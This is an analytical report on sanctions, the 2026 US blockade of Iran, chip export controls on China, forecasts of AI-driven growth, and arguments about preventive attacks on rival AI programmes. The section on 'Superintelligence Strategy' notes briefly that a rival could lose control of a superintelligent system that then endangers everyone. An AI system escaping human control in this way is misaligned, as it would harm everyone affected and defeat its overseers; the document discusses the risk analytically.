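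Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, models the path to war as a series of decisions by the sender. It threatens sanctions, imposes them if the target refuses to yield, and uses force if the target still refuses. It takes each further step only if it cares enough about the issue to accept greater losses. Venteicher tested this on data covering both threatened and imposed sanctions. If one country had sanctioned another, violence between them was more likely in the following year. The model fitted the years after 1990 well, but not the 1970s and 1980s, when governments used sanctions much less.

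In *Sanctioning violence* (2011), Peterson and Drury studied pairs of states from 1914 to 2000, counting disputes separately according to which state started them. They found that a country under sanctions was more likely to be the target of a dispute started by a state other than the one sanctioning it, particularly if the sanctioning state was a large democracy. They think that sanctions weaken other states' inhibitions against attacking the country.

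Japan attacked while under sanctions, but in Venteicher's model and in Peterson and Drury's data, other states attack the sanctioned one, as the American-led coalition attacked Iraq in 1991 after five months of embargo. The studies therefore give little support to the idea that sanctions drive desperate countries to attack. They do suggest that a sanctioned government has some reason to fear attack, which could make it more inclined to strike first.

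It is also hard to tell whether sanctions cause fighting or merely accompany serious quarrels. Suppose there are 1,000 quarrels, 200 serious and 800 minor. Governments impose sanctions in half of the serious ones and a tenth of the minor ones. Fighting breaks out in 10% of the serious quarrels and 1% of the minor ones, whether or not anyone has imposed sanctions. Fighting then follows 6% of the quarrels with sanctions and about 2% of those without, so sanctions look about three times as dangerous even though they have no effect. Researchers can control for alliances, past disputes and military strength, but it is much harder to measure how much governments care about an issue, which drives both sanctions and the use of force in Venteicher's model.

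A sanctioned government's threats are also weak evidence of what it will do. Venteicher opens with North Korea's announcement in April 2009 that it would regard any sanctions over its recent rocket launch as a declaration of war. The UN Security Council tightened sanctions that June, after a North Korean nuclear test, and North Korea did not go to war.

### Iran under blockade

Iran is suffering the most severe cut-off of 2026, but the cut-off did not start the war. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran in February, and the US Navy's present blockade began in mid-July, when Washington reimposed one it had lifted. A blockade also differs from an embargo, in which a country refuses to trade with the target. In a blockade, its warships stop other countries' trade with the target by force, which is itself an act of war.

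The blockade has stopped Iran's oil exports and kept out imports, and Washington has recently begun to restrict trade by land. Ma (2026) reported in *Iran's president admits US economic warfare is more difficult than destruction* that by late November inflation was close to 90%, the state electricity company had begun rolling blackouts, and the government had cut supplies of cheap flour and bread in seven of its 31 provinces. The government had also stopped paying many state workers and pensioners. President Masoud Pezeshkian called the blockade a "silent war" and said it was far harder than one fought with missiles. The American commander in the region says it has cost Iran at least $25 billion in exports and left the Revolutionary Guards unpaid, though he has an interest in saying it works.

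Iran had a cushion, much as Japan had its oil stocks, because tankers already at sea in July kept delivering oil that earned it money. *Iran admits the U.S. blockade is 'more hostile, more vicious'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the floating stock off South-East Asia was almost gone by early December. The CIA director expected Iran's oil income to reach zero by the end of the month.

Iran's response has been violent but limited. In early September three senior Iranian sources told Reuters that the pressure was becoming harder to withstand (Hafezi and McDowall 2026, *US pressure on Iran starting to tell, as sanctions and blockade bite*), and Iran warned that it might escalate militarily. That week the United States attacked targets along Iran's Gulf coast, and Iran struck at American bases in Arab countries. Iran's attacks on commercial ships, some of them deadly, increased in November. The speaker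 of Iran's parliament promised to make the blockade unaffordable for the US military, and on 4 December the Americans lost an F-16 fighter near the Strait of Hormuz. Some officials have suggested sending a large convoy of tankers through the strait to break the blockade, but there was no sign of one by the end of November.

The attacks on shipping look like an attempt to do to Iran's enemies what they are doing to Iran. So far it has mostly failed. Insurance and freight have become more expensive, but with American naval protection, Iran's neighbours are exporting nearly as much oil as before the war. Iran's government also has reasons to wait. President Donald Trump's party lost its majority in Congress in November, and some Republicans are discussing limits on funding for new offensives. Experts think Iran is betting that it can endure hardship longer than Americans will tolerate high petrol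 prices.

It is hard to tell how much of this fighting the blockade caused, because the two sides were already at war when it began. Iran has not responded with anything like Japan's gamble of 1941, perhaps because it has already been hit by American air power and could not hold the strait against the US Navy. But the most dangerous moment may come when Iran's oil money runs out. Its way out is also less clear than Britain's was in 1956, when Britain knew exactly what it had to do to get dollars again. Trump has backed away from talks and says the blockade will make Iran negotiate.

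### Chip controls and the 1941 comparison

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced computer chips and the equipment for making them. The rules covered American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, compare the controls to an economic bomb. American officials said the chips powered China's military modernisation and surveillance, as well as its wider economy.

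Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Trump blocked sales of some less advanced Nvidia chips, then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. In November 2026 a new rule extended the controls to remote access, in which a Chinese company uses chips in a data centre in another country.

Graham Allison and the investor Ray Dalio have both compared the chip controls with the 1941 oil embargo. In both cases, a rising Asian power depends on something that the United States and its friends control, and Washington restricts the supply by gradually tightening export licensing. If China's leaders conclude that the restrictions will only get worse, they may decide, as Japan's did, that waiting is riskier than going to war.

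**Time and substitutes.** Oil is gone once a navy burns it, but a chip works for years. The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. The embargoed country starts with a two-year stock of oil and 100 units of working chips. A tenth of its chips fail each year. Its rival also starts with 100 units of chips and doubles its stock every year.

| Years after the cut-off | Oil left | Chips, with no new supply | Chips, if it makes 30 a year | Rival's chips |
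|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 120 | 200 |
| 2 | 0 | 81 | 138 | 400 |
| 3 | 0 | 73 | 154 | 800 |

After two years, the country without oil can't move its ships. The country without imported chips can still do almost everything it did before, and more if it makes some of its own. But its share of the two countries' combined computing power falls from half to about a sixth in three years. If its home production doubled each year, the share would still fall to a quarter. The chip controls therefore threaten China mainly with displacement. How frightening that is depends on how much the chips it can't import would have added to its growth and military power.

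China already has substitutes, though they cost more or perform worse. In 2023 China's Huawei unveiled a chip made with a 7-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), while Apple and its Taiwanese supplier TSMC were moving to 3 nanometres. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek said it had matched ChatGPT with about 2,000 of Nvidia's less powerful chips, whereas OpenAI had reportedly used 10,000 of the most advanced ones. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, so the real saving was smaller, but better software can make up for some missing hardware. Bradford and colleagues expect China to keep relying on state investment to build its own industry. The controls help that effort in one respect, by pushing Chinese companies to buy from Chinese suppliers.

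**Defence.** Japan's fleet could not fight without oil, but most modern weapons don't need the newest chips. The most advanced American stealth fighter uses systems with 90-nanometre chips, a technology about twenty years old, while the latest iPhones may use 3-nanometre ones. China can make the older kinds itself, so a chip embargo cannot ground its air force in two years. Advanced chips matter more for training AI systems, which may in time improve targeting, codebreaking and weapons design. Over a decade, lacking those chips could weaken China's position against the United States.

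Japan could seize the Dutch oilfields and pump the oil, but an invader of Taiwan could make little use of TSMC's factories there, which make most of the world's advanced chips. The factories need constant foreign supplies and thousands of skilled engineers, and their most important machines come from the Dutch company ASML, which could stop servicing them. People who fear a repeat of 1941 often point to an invasion of the island, which Beijing claims, but an attack would probably stop production for everyone.

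An attack on Taiwan might still appeal to a leader who cared mainly about relative position, because American AI companies also rely on Taiwanese chips and a war would slow them down too. But it would do enormous harm to China, whose own factories use those chips, and it would risk war with a nuclear power. It would also do less to slow the Americans as TSMC and others build factories in the United States.

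The biggest difference from 1941 is that China can retaliate in kind, which gives it a peaceful way out. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs sharply, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Some car factories abroad soon had to pause production. The two governments agreed a truce in May. In October China announced much broader controls, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year.

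A rare-earth cut-off resembles an oil embargo more closely than the chip controls do. Factories use up rare-earth magnets continuously and keep small stocks, so a cut-off can close them within weeks. China can therefore do damage faster than the United States can with chip controls, although other countries could weaken this advantage by opening mines and refineries over several years. Japan had no comparable way to retaliate in 1941. The United States could do without Japanese silk, so Roosevelt could stop trade with Japan with little harm to Americans. Washington now has to expect retaliation each time it tightens the chip controls, and it has already traded away some of its restrictions.

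China's position is worse than Japan's in one respect. The United States told Japan what it wanted, however unacceptable the terms were. The chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead, so no particular concession would persuade Washington to lift them for good. China could offer rare earths in exchange for some chips, as it has done, but a later president could reimpose the limits once the United States had other suppliers. The hold-up problem therefore gives China good reason to become self-sufficient whatever Washington promises.

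Bradford and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a different reason. They argue that domestic politics and business restrain the contest, since companies want to keep selling and governments face legal and political limits. This may be true now, while American chipmakers are eager for Chinese customers. But in the summer of 1941 domestic politics worked the other way, and American officials made Roosevelt's partial embargo total by approving no licences. The chip controls also depend on licences, so they too could become much stricter without a public decision by the president.

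## How far AI could widen the gap between rival economies

American chip controls can leave China behind only to the extent that AI speeds up growth. Economists' serious estimates of how much AI could add to growth range from less than 0.1 to more than 25 percentage points a year. In the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump's economic advisers ask whether AI could bring about a second "Great Divergence". The first came with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled far ahead of the rest.

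### Estimates that start from today's work

The cautious estimates come from multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will improve by the average saving on each. If AI improves 5% of tasks and cuts their cost by 14%, productivity rises by 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu reached the same figure, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). With 15% of tasks and a saving of 40%, the gain is 6%, or about 0.6 points a year, which is the midpoint of the estimates in the Bank's review. Studies of the United States put the share of tasks between 5% and 15%, so much of the disagreement is about how widely firms will use AI.

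This method treats AI as a one-off saving on existing work and leaves out any speedup in research. Acemoglu also made his estimate before AI agents could carry out long software tasks unaided, so his figure for the share of tasks AI affects is probably too low by now.

World Bank economists worked out three scenarios for the years to 2039, starting from productivity growth of 0.8% a year. AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year in the first and 1 point in the second. In the third, the whole world matches the strongest decade of productivity growth on record, which adds about 1.9 points. Electricity may have added 0.9 points a year in Europe once factories had adopted it, and computers and the internet about 0.5 in the United States. The boost in the third scenario is therefore about twice what electricity may have given Europe.

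These scenarios give every country the same gain, so they cannot show a gap opening. Studies that estimate countries separately do find a gap, but mainly between rich and poor. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income ones. *AI Meets Trade*, which covers the larger and richer economies, puts the gain in income per head between 0.1 and 0.95 points a year. Even if two rivals were at opposite ends of that range, the gap between them would widen by less than a point a year. The Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) reports a higher figure for the United States, 1.3 points a year, from Francesco Filippucci and three co-authors. At that rate, the American economy would be about 13% larger after ten years than it would be without AI.

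### Models in which machines replace workers

Models in which AI and robots do the work of people and build more of themselves give much higher estimates. Suppose a robot and the AI that runs it cost $100,000 and add $100,000 a year to output. If the owners spend half of that output on more robots, and a fifth of the robots wear out each year, the stock grows by 30% a year. At a cost of $50,000 it would grow by 80%, and at $250,000 it would not grow at all. Ordinary factories cannot multiply like this for long because they run short of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks, but thought regulation might prevent it.

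The research group Epoch AI built a detailed model of this kind, described in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys chips and research, these automate more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. They then added three factors that slow growth: investors unsure how far automation will go, companies that capture little of the value of their research, and displaced workers who never find other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation.

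The main objection is that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back the rest. If a hospital has unlimited diagnoses but no more nurses, it cannot treat many more patients. GATE allows for this with a parameter, ρ, that measures how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At its default value of −0.65, a simplified version of the formula gives a ceiling on how much the economy's total labour can grow. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a fraction f of tasks and people move to the others, total labour rises by a factor of

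1 / (1 − f)^2.54

If the displaced workers do not move, the exponent falls to 1.54.

| Share of tasks automated | Rise in total labour, if workers move | Rise, if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

The maximum growth rate is low until automation is far advanced. If automating the first 30% of tasks took ten years, labour could grow by at most about 9.5% a year. If it took five years, the limit would be about 20%. The fastest growth in GATE therefore depends on automation happening within a few years.

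Economists still disagree about whether AI will make growth accelerate. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones thinks that such "weak links" will prevent the acceleration many people expect, in both research and production. Tom Davidson and colleagues answer that growth can still accelerate without limit if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

GATE's results give reasons for caution. Its default settings produced world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The same settings also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the commitments behind OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Investors probably saw obstacles that the model leaves out, rather than making a colossal mistake. As Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing GATE*, the model lets software replace all human labour without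 robots or other equipment. But it also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

### Energy and adoption

Even a very capable AI needs electricity, so electricity supply may decide which country benefits first. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to a model of the American energy system. They found that electricity use does not rise in step with AI use, because it also depends on how quickly chips and software become more efficient. If efficiency improves more slowly than expected, China has an advantage, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

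Firms may be slow to adopt AI. Fewer than one in five American firms were using it when the World Bank's economists wrote. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held in December 2025. The price of using some leading models had fallen by more than 99%, yet uncertain rules, cautious managers and doubts about reliability were holding firms back. Participants worked through two scenarios in which AI can do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. In one, regulation and public resistance keep its use patchy, and in the other, it spreads quickly through the whole economy. The technology is the same in both, so two rivals with equally good AI could still grow at quite different rates.

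### What ten years of faster growth would do

The next table takes two economies that start equal, one of which keeps growing at 3% a year.

| Growth of the faster economy | Comparable case | Times the slower one's size after 5 years | After 10 years | Years until it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.07% | Acemoglu's estimate | 1.00 | 1.01 | about 1,000 |
| 4% | World Bank's second scenario | 1.05 | 1.10 | 72 |
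| 4.9% | World Bank's third scenario | 1.10 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 10% | China before 2010 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 30% | Explosive growth | 3.2 | 10.3 | 3 |

The table assumes that only one country gains from AI, so it overstates the gap that any of these forecasts implies.

The third row has a precedent in the American economy, which took about forty years to grow from Britain's size to twice Britain's size. The fourth resembles China's rise between 2000 and 2010, when its economy grew by about 10.5% a year and America's by less than 2%, so China's size relative to the United States rose about 2.3 times. But China started far behind. At market exchange rates, its economy was about an eighth the size of America's in 2000 and two-fifths in 2010. No great power has pulled away that fast from a rival its own size.

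Measurement also affects how large a gap appears. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 and under two-thirds by 2024. China's output grew faster than America's throughout, but the yuan weakened and American prices rose more. Leaders who follow that figure saw China fall back about ten percentage points for reasons that had little to do with what either country could produce.

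In the last row, the faster economy gains about 26% a year on its rival, far more than in any historical rivalry. That is just above the earlier rough threshold for a costless war between equal economies, even if leaders are impatient. The gain in the 10% row, about 7% a year, is below the threshold even if leaders are patient.

### What the figures show so far

AI has not yet changed American growth much. In October 2026 the IMF forecast US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Growth in the third quarter was stronger, at an annual rate of 4.3%, but some of that came from business spending on the AI build-out, which adds to output only while it lasts. AI can raise growth permanently only by raising productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than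 a year earlier, at the low end of its recent range.

China's official figures showed growth of about 5% in both 2024 and 2025, roughly twice the American rate. Measured that way, China was still gaining on the United States while American companies led in AI.

The United States and China are also on the same side of the divide that AI has opened so far. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that 32 economies now produce 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 in the April forecast. The strongest are those that make AI hardware and depend little on Gulf oil. Kurtenbach adds that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

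The gap between American and Chinese AI models is narrow. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in early December 2026 that the best model anyone can download and run, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models on public sale, which are American. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so their lead is probably longer.

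### Why a lead might fade

A lead in AI becomes a large economic gap only if the follower keeps falling further behind. Suppose two economies are the same size, and AI raises one's growth from 3% to 30% before the other makes the same jump. The ratio between them grows by about 26% a year until the second economy also reaches 30% growth, then stops changing. A delay of three months leaves the leader 6% larger than its rival, a year leaves it 26% larger, and three years makes it twice the size.

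Rivals tend to catch up quickly by copying. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI system that answered better when it spent longer on a question. According to the paper, OpenAI made such systems much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph of its performance against computing time. Rivals can also train on the outputs of a model they pay to use, or take apart a robot they have bought. China has the people to do this. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones.

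But a country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. If two countries have the same model, the one with four times as many chips can run four times as many AI workers. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question how much the computing power available for running AI will shape national growth. If it matters a great deal, export controls could keep China behind even when its software is nearly as good.

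Trade would still spread some of the gains. AI's thinking is worth more when combined with factories, materials and skilled manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to instruct German workers in German factories, so the new robots would be made in Germany. If several American companies compete to sell this instruction, German firms will keep much of the profit, but a single American supplier could take most of it.

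*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, 2026) argues that accidents and disruption will reduce AI's benefits, so a country that adopts it later but manages it better could come out ahead. That is plausible while the gains are modest, but at 30% growth a late adopter would have a great deal to make up.

### Why a lead might grow

Davidson mainly asks whether a leading country could keep pulling away from a rival with the same technology. When output can buy more workers in the form of AI and robots, a bigger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. In the equation he uses, the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size, so if an economy of size 30 grows at 3%, a rival of size 20 grows at only 2%.

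| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output a few years later, so it can describe only part of the growth path. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded among themselves. To pull away alone, a country would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

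A leading country would still have to keep its technology from spreading. Its government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad, and it would lose foreign suppliers it could not quickly replace, such as chip equipment makers. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this alone. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls into a wider effort to outgrow authoritarian countries.

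A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks AI will make secrecy easier. Once AI systems do all the important research, no human employee will know enough to leak it, and no human spy can join the team. The commenter concludes that even a small country with a head start of years could outgrow everyone, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The secrecy argument may be right about research, but it is less convincing about chips and robots, which a rival can buy and examine.

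### Exports and taxes

A country can still get richer while another grows faster, as Britain did. AI could also directly harm the slower country through its exports and public finances.

Many countries have grown by selling goods made with cheap labour. Participants in the IMF workshop expected robots to reduce that advantage and draw factories back to rich countries, with investment following. Poorer exporters are most at risk. China is less exposed than it would have been twenty years ago, because its factories now install more than half of the world's new industrial robots. *AI Meets Trade* also points out that countries lagging in AI can gain by buying cheaper goods and services that others produce with it, although they still need something competitive to sell in return.

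Losing exports reduces the government's income too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country produces 100, collects 30 in tax and spends 2 on its armed forces. A rival's AI-equipped firms then take export business worth 10. If the workers and factories stand idle, tax revenue falls by about 3, more than the whole defence budget, and the government also has to support the unemployed. Normally the currency would fall, other exports would become cheaper and most of the workers would find new jobs. That takes years, and in the meantime a fast-growing rival could take more of the country's markets.

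Any country that automates, including the leader, loses tax revenue from wages. The leader can make up some of it by taxing its AI companies. When a follower's firms replace staff with AI services bought from abroad, much of the profit from those services goes to companies based in the leading country.

A follower could also pay more to borrow before it had gained anything from AI. If investors expect very fast growth somewhere, they will want higher interest rates everywhere, as the workshop's participants noted in the case of heavily indebted governments. If a country's debt equals a year's output and rates on all of it rise by two percentage points, the country will pay an extra 2% of its output each year, about as much as many governments spend on defence. Barhoumi and colleagues report that current interest rates give little sign that investors expect such fast growth soon.

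## Whether leaders would treat AI-driven displacement as a threat to survival

The American economy took about forty years to grow from Britain's size to twice Britain's size, and no British government fought to prevent it. If AI raised one country's growth to 30% a year while a rival with an equally large economy kept growing at 3%, the same gap would open in three years. But speed alone would not show the slower country's leaders that their state was in danger. The table compares Japan in 1941, Britain around 1900, and a country whose rival is pulling ahead through AI but still trades with it freely, using the same four questions for each.

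| Question | Japan, 1941 | Britain, about 1900 | A country displaced by a rival's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon does the loss bite? | Within two years, when the oil runs out | Over decades | Within a few years if growth is explosive, otherwise over decades |
| Does it reach national defence? | Yes, the fleet could not sail | Only in a region Britain could leave | Through the military budget, and more directly if AI produces new weapons |
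| Could force repair it? | Yes, by seizing oilfields | No | It could slow the rival but not speed up the attacker |
| Is there an acceptable peaceful way out? | Leaving China, which the leaders refused | Small concessions | Buying, copying or catching up |

### The four questions applied to AI

Japan's planners could measure their oil and calculate when it would run out. Leaders of a country that is only falling behind would have no dwindling supply to measure, so they would have to rely on forecasts. Forecasts for AI range from almost no extra growth to more than 25 extra percentage points a year. AI's military value is also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead.

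This uncertainty could delay a war or hasten one. Leaders who want proof before they act may get it only when the rival has become too strong to attack, and leaders who foresee this may act on a guess. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the long ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that a faster race is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

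Displacement would affect national defence mainly through the budget. Suppose the two economies start equal and the faster one spends 2% of its output on its armed forces. To match that spending, the slower one would need 6.4% of its own output after five years and more than 20% after ten. But if Fearon is right, a country with a secure nuclear force does not have to match its rival. A guest interviewed by Rodriguez notes that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, a wider gap than ten years of 30% growth would open between equals. The United States still has limited leverage over Russia on issues that Russian leaders care about enough to risk nuclear escalation. However, Russia's security depends on its arsenal working, and leaders elsewhere might not trust theirs if they thought AI could find and destroy it.

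Force would be a poor remedy. An attack could destroy a rival's data centres, chip plants or power stations, but it would add nothing to the attacker's own growth. If a rival growing at 30% lost a year of that growth, its economy would be about 21% smaller from then on than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would still keep widening. The delay would be worth much more to a country that could use it to reach similar growth itself, but that country would already be close behind and so would also have the best chance of catching up without a war.

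Leaders may nevertheless care more about the gap with a rival than about their own growth. In a hypothetical example, two countries would each grow at 10% if left alone, but sabotage would cut the victim's growth to 4% and the saboteur's to 9%.

| Who sabotages | A's growth | B's growth | A's growth minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Only A | 9% | 4% | +5 |
| Only B | 4% | 9% | −5 |
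| Both | 3% | 3% | 0 |

Leaders who care only about their own growth will never sabotage, because it lowers that growth by a point whatever the other side does. Leaders who care only about the gap between the two countries' growth rates always will, and if both do, both countries grow at 3%. The concern with the gap does not have to be strong, since with these numbers a leader will choose sabotage if they count each point of the rival's growth as a loss of more than a sixth of a point.

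*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the AI race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would be better off cooperating, which gives the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Sabotage makes sense in a game played once because nobody can retaliate later. But the United States and China will deal with each other for decades, and either could answer sabotage with something much worse.

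A displaced country also has a peaceful way out that requires smaller concessions than Japan's did, because it would not have to give up territory. It can buy AI services, copy the leader's methods or put the technology to better use. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders may be content as a "fast follower" that lets the Americans reach AGI first, and may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Americans have considered the same option. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

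### The argument that survival is at stake

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case that a great power would fear for its existence if a rival were building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival might lose control of the system, which could then endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to design weapons that left other states at its mercy. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that both outcomes would threaten the other powers' survival, so those powers would not wait for the rival to build the system.

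In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that governments would disable a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. A state might begin by spying, then covertly corrupt the rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of its data centres. If these failed, it might fire missiles at the data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The defender could move its computers underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

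Economic displacement is only a small part of this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues do expect countries with more AI chips to outcompete others, because a chip that runs a capable AI agent can do a worker's job. But they advise a country worried about this to build chip factories at home and attract foreign AI scientists. They want governments to reserve sabotage for projects aimed at dominance and to spare data centres that only run consumer services. Their precedents also concern weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union early in the nuclear age, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

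If AI made growth explosive, it would be hard to separate military targets from commercial ones. The chips that train a new system one month can run millions of AI engineers and clerks the next. A government that feared what such a workforce could build, including weapons, would have reason to treat an ordinary commercial data centre as a military target. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. Inspections might work while few sites train dangerous models, but they would not ease a government's fear of a rival's economy itself.

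In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI development seriously enough to delay it by six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down after such an attack. The chance of all three is about 25%. The chance that China would both expect disempowerment and attack is 42%, which seems high for an attack on another nuclear power, though "attack" here includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes.

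Much depends on what counts as disempowerment, which for Delaney includes both the Communist Party's removal from power and China ceasing to be a great power. Britain lost its lead without any danger to its government, whereas Japan's leaders went to war partly to avoid a loss of rank. Faster American growth could end China's standing as a great power, but it would be unlikely to bring down the party unless it caused serious unrest or paid for an American attempt at regime change. Delaney expects an attack mainly because China fears regime change, since the United States has sometimes overthrown governments and could not bind itself once it had a decisive advantage. The United States might instruct its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, but Delaney doubts that it would accept so strict a limit.

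Delaney also gives reasons why China might hold back. It would fear escalation, and it might expect to keep up by copying or stealing American models. There is also no clear line at which to act, because the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually. Deterrence can still work without a clear line, however. Delaney notes that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired.

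In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that a moment of extreme danger would come at all. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Many advances would need years of testing and manufacture before they gave anyone an advantage, so there would be no obvious day to start a war. Mazarr also argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that threatening such strikes might leave both sides constantly on edge. Mazarr would instead have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their own harder to destroy.

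The bargaining models support Mazarr up to a point, because a rising state can offset a series of small losses more easily than one large loss. But an economy growing at 30% a year through thousands of separate inventions and factories, none of them worth fighting a war over, would still pull far ahead of its rival within a few years. Mazarr's point about the time that testing and manufacture take is stronger, because it bears on how fast AI can raise growth as well as on how suddenly it arrives.

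Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics of the original paper in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and threats to sabotage it as self-defence. They also think Americans should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the importance of AI as American analysts are. That is a prudent assumption for a planner, but it needs evidence if it is to describe what Chinese analysts actually think.

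### Who would be more likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash treat the question as political and leave aside whether the technology will arrive. In their framework, as quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, leaders would consider four variables, which are what kind of shift in power to expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival was coming anyway. Expecting the rival to make excessive demands later would be enough for the fourth. Pure economic displacement would mainly affect the expected shift in power, and would not make an attack less costly or more effective.

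An analysis of three scenarios concluded that war was unlikely. It put the odds highest if leaders expect AGI to bring both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. A government that expected a rival to become very rich but not invulnerable would therefore have less reason to attack.

A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the claim that a state would be more willing to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Fearon's condition for preventive war suggests why. Suppose again that the whole future is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. A state that already has AGI expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 once its rival catches up. War is worthwhile if it costs less than 8. A state without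 AGI expects its chance to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 once its rival has a monopoly. War is worthwhile only if it costs less than 4. Both states' chances fall by 40 points, but the monopolist is more likely to win, so war is worthwhile for it at a higher cost.

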